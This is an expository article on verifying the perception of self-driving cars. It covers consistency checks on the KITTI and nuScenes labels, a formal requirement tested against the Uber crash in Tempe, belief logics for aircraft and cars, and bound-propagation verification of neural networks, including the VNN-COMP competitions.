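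In the fifth frame, the cyclist's identifier is attached to a rectangle around somebody else. The formula fails for this frame too, but this time the identity is wrong and the label may be right. A failed check therefore doesn't show what went wrong. For most of their formulas, the researchers assume that a tracking program gives every object a unique and lasting identifier. They can relax this assumption by looking for overlapping regions instead, but the formulas become more complicated.

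Another requirement is that if the software is confident about an object well away from the edge of the image, and the object is missing from the next frame, something else must be hiding it. The team used this formula to check KITTI's own labels, which researchers normally treat as the true scene. In 17 of the 21 sequences, they found inconsistencies in which objects were labeled "largely occluded". In one sequence of 390 images, the tool took less than two seconds to find three frames in which a car's "largely occluded" label didn't fit the other labels. A frame-by-frame score would count a perception program as wrong for disagreeing with these labels.

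A formula checked on nuScenes, another public dataset, required any car approaching on the road ahead to be present in the previous frame too. One recording violated this requirement because its labels omitted a car from the first of two frames. The camera showed the car in both frames, but the labels followed the lidar, which detected it only in the second.

A system can pass a check simply because the requirement never applied. For example, one requirement applies to pedestrians detected with a confidence above 0.8, and the six KITTI frames satisfy it only because no pedestrian in them exceeds that confidence. The requirement about vanishing objects also holds in these frames because every object is close to the edge of the image. Logicians call such results vacuous. Anyone who reports that a system met its requirements should therefore also report how often each requirement applied.

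### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car driving itself at about 70 km/h struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The operator who was supposed to supervise the car had been looking down, and her phone was streaming a television show. The NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, found from the software's records that radar first detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the impact, when the car was more than 100 metres away and had plenty of time to stop.

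Uber's software used an object's type and tracking history (the places where the sensors had already detected it) to predict its path. It predicted that a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would continue along that lane, but it treated an unknown object as stationary. Its fatal weakness was that it stopped using an object's history whenever it reclassified the object.

A requirement that rules this out could read as follows. From the moment the software detects an object, and for as long as the object remains in view, the perceived scene contains it under the same identifier, with a movement history that reaches back to the first detection. In logic, this becomes:

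□ ∀*a*@*x*. ( ( ∃*b*. ( *b* = *a* ∧ history(*b*) ≥ τ − *x* ) ) W ¬view(*a*) )

Here, *x* is the moment at which the formula picks out object *a*, and τ is the current time, so τ − *x* is the time elapsed since then. The part before W requires some object *b* in the current frame to have the same identifier as *a* and a history at least that long. W requires this to remain true unless *a* goes out of view. STPL does not include the functions *history* and *view*, but its software lets users add their own. The formula stores only one moment, so it belongs to the fragment that software can check in polynomial time.

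The table compares the requirement with the NTSB's timeline. The last two columns follow from the recorded times at which the kind changed.

| Seconds before impact | Kind | Predicted path | History required (s) | History in use (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle (radar) | None | 0 | 0 |
| 5.2 | Unknown (lidar) | Stationary | 0.4 | 0 |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary | 1.4 | 0 |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the left of the car | 1.7 | 0.3 |
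| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown | Alternates between stationary and along the left lane | 1.8 to 2.9 | 0 after each change |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary | 3.0 | 0 |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane | 3.1 | 0.1 |
| 1.5 | Unknown | Stationary, partly in the car's lane | 4.1 | 0 |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | 4.4 | 0 |

The software first broke the requirement 5.2 seconds before the impact, when it treated the lidar detection as a new object, and broke it again each time it changed the object's kind. The woman was walking steadily across the road from left to right, so even two seconds of unbroken history should have shown that she was heading for the car's lane. Instead, the software repeatedly predicted that she would stay where she was or travel along the lane beside the car. It did not recognise that a collision was imminent until 1.2 seconds before the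 impact, when avoiding her would have taken harder braking or steering than its design allowed.

Applying the formula to this log requires knowing that all these detections were of one woman, which investigators knew but the software didn't. If *view* relied on the software's identifiers, the first breach would go unnoticed, because the object detected by radar would seem to have gone out of view. A tester has to use other evidence, such as the raw sensor data, to decide whether an object is still there.

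The requirement lets the software change an object's kind, as long as it keeps the object's history. This makes it more useful here than a ban on changing labels, which would also prevent the software from correcting a mistake. Hekmatnejad and colleagues suggest relaxing their requirement on labels if it proves too strict, for instance by accepting the right kind in four frames out of five. Program B in the cyclist example would pass this relaxed version. In Uber's software, however, each of Program B's label changes would have discarded the history, leaving at most four frames for predicting the cyclist's movement. Whether a tolerance is acceptable depends on how the rest of the system handles the errors.

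After the crash, Uber changed its software to keep an object's history when the software reclassifies the object. According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, the company replayed the sensor data from the crash through a September 2018 version of the software. Uber reported that this version recognised the woman as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original time of impact, predicted that she would cross, and began controlled braking more than four seconds before impact. The result is encouraging, but it comes from the company's own simulation. The new version also included other changes, so the replay doesn't show how much difference keeping the history made.

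### From labels to concepts

STPL specifications apply to the finished list of objects, so they can rule out a label that conflicts with other entries but can't show why the network produced it. In *Concept-Based Analysis of Neural Networks via Vision-Language Models*, Mangal, Păsăreanu and colleagues (2024) instead write requirements about the inside of the network. An image classifier converts an image into a long list of internal numbers, called features, and then computes a label from them.

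The researchers take the meanings of these features from a vision-language model trained on a very large number of captioned images. The model represents both images and phrases as lists of numbers, and an image usually ends up close to phrases that describe it. The researchers fit a mathematical map from the classifier's features to those of the vision-language model. A phrase such as "has wheels" then corresponds to a direction among the classifier's features, and software can measure how strongly an image points that way. They can then state a requirement such as "if the label is truck, then 'has wheels' is stronger than 'has ears'", and a solver can check it for a range of feature values, not just individual images.

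The team demonstrated the method on a ResNet, a common type of image network, with CLIP as the vision-language model. The ResNet had learned from RIVAL-10, a dataset with ten classes that include trucks and cars, but also cats and frogs. The experiment shows that requirements in human terms can be checked on a real network, but not that the method works for a street scene with dozens of objects, many of them partly hidden.

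The proof also assumes that the link between features and words is accurate. The map is an approximation fitted to examples, and it may be inaccurate for unusual images. The vision-language model may also represent the phrase inaccurately. For example, wheels mostly appear in photographs of roads, so the direction for "has wheels" may partly represent tarmac. The solver would then prove a statement about wheels and tarmac that readers would take to be about wheels alone. Because the check starts from the features, it also doesn't establish that the network computes suitable features from the pixels.

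Some recent driving systems explain their decisions in words. In a system described by Manas and colleagues, a program retrieves the traffic laws that apply to a situation and a large language model interprets them for the planner. When the car approaches a school bus with flashing lights, the system finds the relevant law, concludes that the car should stop and explains why. Engineers could write requirements about these explanations. They could require, for instance, that the car stop whenever its explanation mentions a school bus with flashing lights, but a system that never mentions the bus would also meet this requirement.

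Requirements are also useful during training. Several methods in the same survey penalise a network when its labels break a logical rule. One of them improved a standard measure of detection accuracy by up to 3.95% when only a fifth of the training data had labels. Such training makes violations rarer but does not rule them out, so someone still has to check the trained network. Another method in the survey works on a network's output instead. It produces sets of possible answers about a road user's kind, location and action, and uses a graph of how these relate to make the sets consistent with each other. On two collections of driving recordings, this increased consistency by up to 30%.

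### Consistent and wrong

If Uber's software had labelled the woman in Tempe as a vehicle from first detection to last, under one identifier and with a complete history, it would have met the requirement on history and the stricter one on labels. It might also have predicted her path better. But the perceived scene would still have been wrong, as it was when the software classified a pushchair as a litter bin.

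Comparing parts of the perception software with each other makes such errors easier to find, but it can't always identify which part is wrong. *Monitoring and Diagnosability of Perception Systems* (Antonante, Spivak and Carlone, 2020) adapts a 1960s theory about computers that test one another. In one example, five processors form a ring and each tests the next. If at most one is faulty, the pattern of passed and failed tests shows which one it is. If two may be faulty, different pairs can produce the same pattern, so the tests can't always identify the faulty processors.

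A system that must always be able to identify up to *t* faulty components needs at least 2*t* + 1 components, and at least *t* others must test each one. Most of the components therefore have to be working, which is hard to guarantee when their faults have a common cause. If the camera software and the lidar software were trained on recordings in which hardly anyone pushed a bicycle, both may make the same mistake about a person pushing one, and comparing their outputs would not reveal the error.

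A list of requirements can also be incomplete in ways that the list itself does not reveal. The NTSB found that the design of Uber's software "did not include a consideration for jaywalking pedestrians", and checking the software against that design would not have exposed the gap. The requirements that Hekmatnejad and colleagues formalise deal mainly with stable labels, plausible movement, overlap and hidden objects. A program that never detected any pedestrians could satisfy most of them. Ruling out such a program takes a requirement about the true scene, and somebody then has to establish what was in that scene. The same information is needed to check a perception contract, which states how closely the perceived scene must match the true one for the rest of the system to be safe.

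Requirements can be wrong as well as missing. One of the STPL examples requires that, for a second after the software confidently detects a pedestrian, the pedestrian's rectangle not overlap with any other. This may be sensible on an empty pavement, but a program that had correctly detected both the woman in Tempe and her bicycle would have violated it, because she was walking right beside the bicycle.

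Consistency checks are useful because a failure is much stronger evidence than a pass. If the software labels the same object as a vehicle and, a tenth of a second later, as a bicycle, at least one of the labels is wrong. Engineers can conclude this without knowing the true scene, so they can search unlabelled recordings for such errors. The faults in KITTI show that this works even on data that many researchers had already used. In Tempe, the label alternated between vehicle and unknown for more than a second before the software settled on a bicycle. If the same thing had happened on earlier test drives, a check of those recordings could have found it without a crash. Detecting such a failure and responding to it while driving is harder, because the car has only seconds to do so.

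## Can a proof take account of what the car believes?

Comparing parts of the perceived scene with each other can expose errors, but a safety proof has to connect the perceived scene to the true one. Some logics can do this because their formulas include both the true value of a quantity, such as the distance to a pedestrian, and the value the car believes. Researchers call these logics doxastic, from the Greek word for belief. "Belief" here means information that the software acts on, and implies nothing about whether a machine has a mind.

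### Possible worlds

A possible world is a description of how things might be. The car's software keeps a set of worlds that it can't rule out. The software believes a statement if it is true in all of these worlds, and considers it possible if it is true in at least one.

In the earlier example of the zebra crossing, the front wheel of a pushchair is visible beyond a parked van. Suppose the software considers three worlds possible: an adult is standing behind the pushchair, an adult is pushing it into the road, or somebody has left it unattended at the kerb. The car believes that there is a pushchair, because all three worlds contain one. It believes neither that there is an adult nor that there isn't, because only two of them contain one. A plain list of detected objects would leave out the adult both when the car was unsure and when it was certain that nobody was there, but only the unsure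 car has a reason to slow down.

Unlike knowledge, belief can be false. If a car knows something, the actual world must be among those it considers possible, but a car with a false belief may have excluded it. For example, if the software has labelled the pushchair as a litter bin, every world the car considers possible contains a bin where the pushchair is.

Engineers sometimes use "knowledge" more loosely. Ghosh, Salamati and Soudjani (2024), in *Logic-based Knowledge Awareness for Autonomous Agents in Continuous Spaces*, give a simulated car a "knowledge base" of traffic rules. When its sensors detect a no-entry sign, the software adds the matching rule to the specification and computes a controller that provably obeys it. If the sensors miss a sign, the software doesn't add its rule, and the guarantee doesn't cover it.

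### An aircraft with an imprecise altimeter

*Dynamic Doxastic Differential Dynamic Logic for Belief-Aware Cyber-Physical Systems* (Martins, Platzer and Leite, 2019) adds beliefs to the logic behind the theorem prover KeYmaera X. The motivation comes from aviation, where critical parts rarely fail, so accidents often begin with a difference between what the pilots believe and what is true. The paper cites three crashes in which faulty sensors misled the pilots, including Air France 447 in 2009 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in 2019. The three crashes killed 574 people.

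The new logic, d4L, adds an observation step to the usual KeYmaera X loop, which becomes observe, decide, move, repeat. It also has separate variables for facts and beliefs. In the paper's example, alt is the true altitude and altₐ is the altitude the pilot perceives. Movement changes only alt and learning changes only altₐ, so the aircraft can sink while the pilot's beliefs stay the same.

The learning operator, L, runs a short program in every world the pilot considers possible, and the outcomes together form the new set of worlds. A test, marked with a question mark, removes the worlds that fail it. The instruction altₐ := ∗ instead creates a world for every possible number.

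In the example, an aircraft must stay above the ground. It can climb or descend at a rate of 1, in thousands of feet per second, which is far too fast for a real airliner but keeps the arithmetic simple. *T* is the longest time between two decisions, and ε is the upper bound on the altimeter's error.

| Step | Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Start | alt > 0, *T* > 0 | The aircraft is above the ground. |
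| Observe | L(altₐ := ∗; ?(altₐ − alt < ε)) | The pilot drops earlier beliefs about altitude and considers possible any value less than ε above the true one. |
| Descend | ?B(altₐ − *T* − ε > 0); v := −1 | The pilot may descend if certain that there is enough height, even with the worst error. |
| Climb | ?P(altₐ − *T* − ε ≤ 0); v := 1 | The pilot climbs if it is possible that there isn't. |
| Move | t := 0; t′ = 1, alt′ = v & t < *T* | The aircraft climbs or descends for less than *T* seconds. |
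| Requirement | alt > 0 | The aircraft is still above the ground after any number of cycles. |

The proof shows that if the aircraft is above the ground at the start of a cycle, it is still above the ground at the end. This is obvious when it climbs. When it descends, the proof combines the observation's guarantee that alt > altₐ − ε with the pilot's belief that altₐ > *T* + ε to conclude that alt > *T*. This conclusion no longer involves the perceived altitude, so it is a fact about the aircraft. Descending for less than *T* seconds lowers the aircraft by less than *T*, so it stays above the ground.

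For example, if *T* is one second and ε is 100 feet, the pilot descends only when certain that the perceived altitude is above 1,100 feet. The true altitude is then above 1,000 feet, and the aircraft loses less than 1,000 feet before the next decision.

The model's only assumption about perception is the test altₐ − alt < ε. It rules out every world in which the altimeter reads 100 feet or more too high, so the proof does not cover an altimeter that reads 500 feet too high. *Belief-Aware Cyber-Physical Systems*, a project poster by Platzer and Martins, describes such conditions on belief and truth as critical to the safety argument.

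This assumption is easy to get wrong. An introductory version of the example in the 2019 paper has the inequality reversed, as alt − altₐ < ε. That limits how far the altimeter can read too low but not how far it can read too high, so a pilot could be certain of having enough height and still descend into the ground.

The proved version has the inequality in the right direction, but its bound applies only to readings that are too high. The pilot has to consider extremely low altitudes possible, so can never be certain of having room to descend. Under the logic's definitions, the aircraft in this model only climbs. The theorem is correct, but its claim about descending is vacuous, like the perception requirements that held only because they never applied. Limiting the error in both directions, as the paper does in another example, fixes this. The aircraft can then descend whenever its true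 altitude is above *T* + 2ε, and the proof still works.

### The same argument for two cars

A similar model can describe a car that follows another. Let *gap* be the true distance between them, *r* the radar's reading and *gap*ₐ the distance in a world that the rear car considers possible. *D* is the safe distance under Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), which was 40.4 metres in the earlier example of two cars travelling at 72 km/h. Each cycle has four steps:

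1. Measure: r := ∗; ?(|r − gap| ≤ ε). The radar returns some reading within ε of the true distance.
2. Learn: L(gapₐ := ∗; ?(|gapₐ − r| ≤ ε)). The car considers possible every distance within ε of the reading.
3. Decide: if B(gapₐ > D), the car may continue, within the RSS limit on acceleration. Otherwise it brakes.
4. Move: both cars move for at most half a second, the response time in the RSS example.

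Suppose the radar is never wrong by more than ε = 2 metres, and it reads 43 metres. The car then considers distances from 41 to 45 metres possible. All of them exceed the minimum safe distance of 40.4 metres, so it may continue. At a reading of 42 metres, the true distance could be as short as 40 metres, so the car brakes. The true distance is always among those the car considers possible, so whenever the car believes the distance is safe, it is safe, and the RSS proof applies.

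The front car's speed needs an error bound too, because *D* depends on it. If the self-driving car might overestimate that speed by 2 m/s, as in the earlier example, *D* rises to 45.1 metres, and the car may continue only if the radar reads more than 47.1 metres.

Suppose the true distance is 38 metres and the radar still reads 43. The car falsely believes that it has at least 41 metres, and it can't detect the mistake from its set of possible worlds. d4L can describe this situation, which a logic of knowledge would rule out by definition. But the proof doesn't cover it, because the test in the measuring step excludes such a large error. The result depends on ε, which someone has to obtain by measuring how the real sensors and software perform.

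Some errors can't be measured as a number, so ε can't limit them. If the software misses the front car altogether, there is no reading to compare with the true distance. If it confuses a litter bin with a pushchair, there is no numerical difference to limit. The variables in d4L are real numbers, so the logic suits distances and speeds much better than kinds of objects.

### When are belief operators worth the trouble?

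Martins and colleagues acknowledge that their example also works without belief operators. An engineer can treat altₐ as an ordinary variable that the altimeter sets to any value within the error, and prove that the aircraft is safe for every such value. This is simpler, and KeYmaera X can already handle it.

They argue that the translation soon becomes confusing. Suppose the pilot wants to stay above a cruising altitude *A*, descends quickly if certain of having enough height, and descends gently if that is merely possible. The condition for the quick descent is altₐ − *T* − ε > *A*, and the condition for the gentle one is altₐ − *T* + ε > *A*. They differ only in the sign of ε, and a reader has to work out which one means certainty and which means possibility. The translation also works only for requirements that something bad never happens. It fails for requirements that the aircraft can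 reach some goal, because one favourable run is enough to satisfy them in this logic, and a single lucky reading could provide it.

This is a good argument for belief operators in complicated models, though a model with one distance and one fixed error hardly needs them. They are more useful when the software can't tell which of several explanations is correct. In d4L, L(pedestrian ∪ cyclist) means that the car learns that an object is a pedestrian or a cyclist, but not which, so it must allow for both. L(pedestrian) ∪ L(cyclist) means that it learns which one the object is. Martins and colleagues needed separate proof rules for these cases, because a rule that treated them as equivalent could prove false statements.

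Beliefs in d4L are always about the physical world, so a formula can't state that the car believes another driver believes she has priority. Rakow (2023), in *Framing Relevance for Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems*, accepts the same restriction for a different framework, arguing that safety-critical systems usually plan conservatively instead. Conservative planning is sensible when the car is deciding whether to brake, but it helps less at a narrow bridge where two drivers are each waiting for the other to go.

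### What does the car need to know?

Rakow asks which facts a system needs in order to perform as well as possible. A car approaching a pedestrian crossing has to slow down for people who want to cross, but it doesn't need to know the colour of their shirts. It also doesn't need to count them, unless it is also meant to save time. Group size then matters, because a large group takes longer to cross and a detour may be quicker.

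The framework, which extends work Rakow published in 2022, separates the design-time world from the car's beliefs. The design-time world is the engineers' model of traffic, perhaps based on test catalogues, and it serves as the true scene. The car's beliefs are sets of imagined worlds, each with its own past, present and possible futures. The imagined worlds can be much simpler than the design-time world, which doesn't have to be among them. The car observes part of the design-time world, forms a belief, and chooses the action that works best in the worlds it imagines. That action changes the design-time world, and the cycle repeats.

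Rakow treats this as a game between the car and its environment. A procedure decides whether any way of forming beliefs would let the car do as well as if it could observe everything, and constructs one if it exists. To find what is relevant, engineers remove observations, prior knowledge or possible beliefs from the model and check whether the car still performs as well. Several minimal combinations may be sufficient. For example, suppose a car must work out its average acceleration, and rain disturbs its measurements of position but not speed. It then needs its speed and a clock. If the car can assume it won't rain, its position and a clock are enough. An operational design domain that excludes rain can therefore make the speed sensor unnecessary, but the car then relies on there being no rain.

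Another of Rakow's examples shows that a car can succeed even when its beliefs are false. Two cars, Ego and Other, are approaching each other in separate lanes, and Ego wants to turn left without a collision. In the design-time world, Ego should turn if Other is red and drive on if it is blue. Ego's faulty sensor always swaps the two colours. When Other is blue, Ego therefore believes it is red, but in the worlds Ego imagines, the right response to a red car is to drive on. The two errors cancel out, so Ego performs as well as if it knew the truth.

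A proof that Ego performs optimally would be correct but would show very little about whether Ego understands the scene. If a mechanic repaired the sensor, Ego would start to turn at the wrong times. True information can also do harm. In a variant of the example where a built-in rule correctly links colour to speed, Ego can no longer choose the right action from its beliefs. An engineer could program Ego to swap the colours back, but Rakow would call that system automatic rather than autonomous, because its actions don't follow from what it believes.

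A car doesn't need to be right about everything. Rakow suggests that an engineer might accept a car that mistakes a giant flower pot for a litter bin. Mistaking a pushchair for a litter bin is more serious. A score that counts wrong labels treats the two errors alike, but Rakow's test would distinguish them if the design-time world included pushchairs that enter the road.

Rakow intends the method for early design, when models are still simple, and the running example has only two cars. Checking a given way of forming beliefs also requires a finite set of rules that determine the belief from the observations, and a large neural network doesn't come with such rules. Rakow leaves for future work the question of how far the real world may differ from the design-time world.

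### Programs that never knowingly choose danger

Dennis and Fisher, two of the researchers behind the Highway Code program RoTRA, also helped develop a way to verify BDI agents, which store their beliefs explicitly and are organised around beliefs, desires (goals) and intentions (the actions they have committed to). *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems* (2013) argues that the most important thing to verify is that the agent never deliberately chooses something it believes is unsafe. The proof concerns only what the agent chooses given its beliefs, so it does not need a detailed model of the surroundings.

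*A Rational Agent Controlling an Autonomous Vehicle* (2017) describes a rational agent for a vehicle, written in the GWENDOLEN language. A model checker, AJPF, can examine every path through a GWENDOLEN program. *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (2026) still recommends this approach and notes that AJPF checks the same code that the agent will run, so nobody has to build a separate model by hand. The check is done before the agent runs, so it doesn't slow the agent down.

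The requirement in the 2013 paper is □B(¬bad), which means that the agent always believes that nothing bad is happening. The paper's paraphrase, that the agent never believes that something bad happens, is weaker. A car with no belief about the pavement behind the van satisfies the weaker version and may drive past at full speed. The stronger version requires the car to believe that the pavement is clear, or to drive in a way that is safe if it isn't.

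Neither version establishes that the beliefs are true. The 2026 paper's example is a proof that an agent will eventually believe it has reached its destination. An agent with a faulty position estimate can meet this requirement on the wrong street. AJPF's requirement language also has an operator for percepts, meaning properties that are true in the environment, so an engineer could require the agent to believe there is an obstacle whenever there is one. But the percepts in the check come from the model. A successful proof would show that the program correctly handles the information it receives, but the camera could still miss the obstacle.

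Such proofs can help assign responsibility after a crash. If investigators know that the program never chooses an action it believes to be unsafe, they can concentrate on how it formed a false belief. An agent with the same beliefs as Uber's software in Tempe could have driven on until 1.2 seconds before the impact without choosing any action it believed to be unsafe.

### Do neural networks have beliefs of this kind?

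A proof about what a car understands would have to connect the facts, the car's beliefs and the actions that follow from those beliefs. Doxastic logics can express all three precisely, but the examples so far are much simpler than city traffic and assume that someone can list the car's beliefs.

In a modular system, the perceived scene is the natural candidate for what the car believes. But perception networks usually produce scores rather than sets of possible worlds. If a network gives an object a score of 0.90 for "litter bin", 0.07 for "pushchair" and 0.03 for "dog", an engineer has to decide which the car should consider possible. With a cut-off of 0.1, the car believes the object is a bin, but with a cut-off of 0.05, it also has to allow for a pushchair. d4L has no probabilities, so it can't be used to choose the cut-off, which may determine whether the car brakes.

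End-to-end systems present a more basic problem, because much of what influences their driving is a set of internal numbers with no agreed meaning. Researchers face a similar problem with language models. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2025) proposes four criteria for deciding whether something inside such a model counts as a belief: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. It also draws on experiments that show the limits of relying on any single criterion.

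The criterion of use seems especially important for driving. Researchers might find a pattern in a network's internal numbers that reliably indicates a pedestrian, and prove that it appears whenever a pedestrian is visible in a given set of images. If the part of the network that plans the path does not use this pattern, the car could still hit the pedestrian.

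## What can be proved about the neural network that reads the camera?

The numbers inside a trained neural network normally stay fixed while the car drives, so the network is a very long formula. Software can prove statements about its output even if nobody knows what the numbers mean. A typical statement is that the steering angle stays within a given range for every image in a given set. Most tools prove such statements by bound propagation, which processes the whole set at once and computes a range that contains every possible output.

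### A network small enough to check by hand

Many networks consist largely of units that compute a weighted sum and replace a negative result with zero. Engineers call this replacement ReLU (rectified linear unit), so ReLU(3) = 3 and ReLU(−3) = 0. Suppose a tiny network has one input *s* between 0 and 1, which could stand for the amount of fog in an image. Its output is the sum of two units, ReLU(2*s* − 1) and ReLU(1 − 2*s*).

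The simplest form of bound propagation keeps only the smallest and largest possible value of each quantity. Since *s* lies between 0 and 1, 2*s* − 1 lies between −1 and 1, and the first unit lies between 0 and 1. The second unit has the same range, so the output must lie between 0 and 2. This range is correct but wider than necessary, because the calculation ignores how the two units are related. The first unit reaches 1 only at *s* = 1 and the second only at *s* = 0, so they can't both reach 1 for the same image.

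Splitting the range of *s* at 0.5 solves the problem. In the lower half, the first unit is always 0 and the second lies between 0 and 1. In the upper half, it is the other way round. The output therefore lies between 0 and 1 in both halves, which is its true range.

If the output must never exceed 1.5, only the second calculation proves that the network meets the requirement. Loose bounds can prevent a proof that a safe network is safe, but they can't make an unsafe network pass. Testing can make an unsafe network look safe because it can miss the inputs where the network fails. Someone who tested only *s* = 0 and *s* = 1 would get an output of 1 both times and might conclude that fog makes no difference, although the output drops to 0 halfway between them.

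### Straight lines and exact answers

CROWN, a method published in 2018, gets tighter bounds by enclosing each unit between two straight lines. If *z* lies between −1 and 1, ReLU(*z*) is never above the line (*z* + 1)/2 and never below 0. The first unit, with *z* = 2*s* − 1, is therefore at most *s*, and the second, with *z* = 1 − 2*s*, is at most 1 − *s*. Their sum is between 0 and *s* + (1 − *s*) = 1, so CROWN finds the true range without splitting anything. The *s* terms can cancel because the lines preserve how each unit depends on *s*.

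In larger networks, the bounds given by the lines are somewhat loose. In the example, they allow any output from 0 to 1 at *s* = 0.5, while the true output is 0, and later layers can magnify such gaps. Tools therefore combine the lines with splitting, a strategy known as branch and bound. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) observe in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* that the best tools seem to be converging on this combination, running on graphics processors.

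Exact solvers avoid the slack. Every ReLU unit is either on, and passes its input through unchanged, or off, and returns 0. Once a solver has fixed which units are on, the network is a linear function and the question becomes a set of linear inequalities. To find out whether the small network's output can exceed 1.1, a solver can check the case where the first unit is on and the second is off. The output is then 2*s* − 1, which exceeds 1.1 only if *s* is greater than 1.05, outside the permitted range. The other combinations don't allow an output above 1.1 either, so the output can't exceed that limit. If the limit is 0.9 instead, the solver finds a counterexample such as *s* = 0.97.

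A network with 300 units has up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations of units being on or off, a number with 91 digits. Reluplex, which Katz and colleagues published in 2017, avoids checking most of them by fixing a unit as on or off only when it can't make progress otherwise. Its best-known test was ACAS Xu, a group of 45 networks with 300 units each that advise aircraft how to avoid a collision. Kaulen and colleagues report that the original checks took between seconds and days, and some never finished. The competition now allows 116 seconds for each check.

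Better solvers won't remove the difficulty altogether. One set of competition tasks consists of logic puzzles rewritten as ReLU networks. A solver that was fast on every network would therefore also solve every puzzle of this kind quickly, which no known method can do.

### How large a network can the tools handle?

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that 13 tools competed on 3,618 tasks in the latest competition, held in July 2026. The ACAS Xu networks have about 13,000 parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and the largest network, the image classifier VGG16, has 138 million. The size of VGG16 alone doesn't show that the tools are close to practical use, because some of its tasks allow only a single pixel of one photograph to change, while others allow changes to all 150,528 input values.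 The final scores also don't show how many tasks the tools solved, because the best tool on each group of tasks receives 100 points for that group whether it solved nearly all of them or only a few.

Many of the current driving systems that Guan and colleagues survey use transformers, which relate every part of their input to every other part. The competition has two small image transformers with up to 76,000 parameters. Their developers reduced the number of layers to make verification feasible, and the networks classify only about 60% of ordinary test images correctly. Mitra and colleagues note that perception networks can have billions of parameters, at least seven times as many as VGG16 and more than ten thousand times as many as these transformers.

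Verification tools are complicated programs, so they can be wrong too. VNN-COMP awards 10 points for a correct answer and deducts 150 for an incorrect one. In the main part of the 2025 competition, Kaulen and colleagues counted 62 answers that were incorrect or lacked a valid counterexample. Of these, 55 came from a tool that bases its claims of safety on sampling, and none came from the winner, α,β-CROWN.

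Some disagreements come from rounding. Verification tools often assume exact arithmetic, but computers run the network with a limited number of digits, the last of which can depend on the hardware. Kaulen and colleagues found counterexamples that broke a requirement on one machine but not on another. When they also accepted counterexamples that fell short of breaking the requirement by up to a millionth, the number of faulty answers rose from 62 to 495. Carmakers can address this by leaving a margin larger than any rounding error, or by using a tool that accounts for rounding on the car's processor.

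### Which images does the proof cover?

A faster solver helps only if the set of images is worth checking. The usual set contains every image that can be made by changing each pixel of one photograph slightly and independently. In the transformer tasks, each colour value may shift by 1/255 of the full scale, which is too little to notice. A proof for this set rules out certain forms of deliberate tampering, but it gives little assurance about dusk or fog, which cause large, coordinated changes across thousands of pixels.

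Allowing larger changes doesn't work. Suppose dusk darkens most of an image by 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. If every pixel may change by up to 0.3, the set of allowed images includes the dusk image, but also images with a pedestrian drawn on the empty road, up to 0.6 brighter than the surroundings. A good network should respond differently to the images with a pedestrian, so the verifier would find a counterexample regardless of how the network performs at dusk.

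Describing the change with a few parameters is more useful. Brightness needs only one, a number added to every pixel. In a well-known formula for fog, an object *d* metres away with brightness *J* in clear air has brightness *Jt* + *A*(1 − *t*) in the image, where *A* is the brightness of the fog and *t* = e^(−β*d*) is the share of the object's light that gets through. The single parameter β sets the fog's density. A verifier then has to examine a curve through the space of images instead of a huge box.

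However, fog that looks realistic can still affect a network differently from the fog it imitates. *Testing Between the Test Cases* (Ghalan, Rodgers and Asher, 2026) tried the fog formula on networks that steer a simulated car. The formula reproduced the simulator's foggy images fairly well, accounting for about 85% of the variation on the road surface. But the networks reacted far more strongly to the formula's fog than to the simulator's, so the researchers abandoned the formula.

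Another approach computes the images from a three-dimensional model of the scene as the camera moves. One group of VNN-COMP tasks does this for indoor objects, but the camera moves only about a hundredth of a millimetre or turns a tiny fraction of a degree. A car travelling at 50 km/h covers a hundredth of a millimetre in less than a millionth of a second.

### Traffic signs and detected objects

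Two groups of VNN-COMP tasks are closer to what a driving system has to recognise. One uses three networks that classify traffic signs. Their developers restricted most or all of the parameters to +1 or −1, which makes the networks small enough for cheap hardware. The most accurate network classified 96.5% of German test signs correctly, but only 88.2% of Belgian and 81.5% of Chinese signs of the kinds it had learned. The group has 45 tasks, covering three images per network and five limits on how much every pixel may vary: 1, 3, 5, 10 or 15 brightness levels. In each task, a verifier has eight minutes to determine whether such variation can change the network's label for the image.

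Even if a tool proved all these labels stable, the result would cover nine photographs and small changes to them. It would not cover a sign with a sticker on it or one half hidden by a branch. In ordinary testing, the best network misread almost one in five of the Chinese signs, and making its labels more stable would not correct those errors.

The other group concerns an object detector, which has to locate objects as well as name them. It is a much smaller version of the popular detector YOLOv2 and works on images of 52 by 52 pixels. For each image, it proposes 845 rectangles, each with a label and a confidence score. After any permitted change to the pixels, at least one rectangle must still identify the same object with sufficient confidence.

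This is a sensible first requirement, because a detector that loses a pedestrian after a tiny change is dangerous. But it doesn't rule out false detections, so a network that also reported a non-existent lorry in the car's lane could pass. It also covers only the network's raw output. A detector normally has a further step that discards overlapping rectangles, and a fault there could still remove the pedestrian from the perceived scene.

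### Four steering networks in fog and darkness

Ghalan and colleagues, at Western Michigan University, compared proofs about networks with how those networks drove in CARLA, a widely used driving simulator. They used two of its roads, a motorway-like highway and an urban arterial road with tighter bends. The simulated car travelled at a constant 20 mph (8.9 metres per second). A network turned each camera image into a steering command and controlled nothing else.

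Each road had two networks, one trained only on clear images and the other on a mixture of clear weather, fog, night and low sun. For the highway, the clear-trained network had 5,152 ReLU units and the mixed-trained one had 15,456. For the arterial, they had 50,944 and 101,888. To keep the networks this small, the researchers first trained a larger network on each road and then trained the small ones to imitate it.

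The simulator can render the same view twice, once in clear weather and once in fog. The researchers blended the two images pixel by pixel:

image(*s*) = clear + *s* × (foggy − clear)

At *s* = 0 the image is clear, at *s* = 1 it is fully foggy, and at *s* = 0.5 it is an equal mixture of the two. The researchers did the same for night and low sun. For each recorded camera position, they divided the range of *s* into 16 pieces and used CROWN to calculate an upper limit on how far the steering could move from its value in the clear image.

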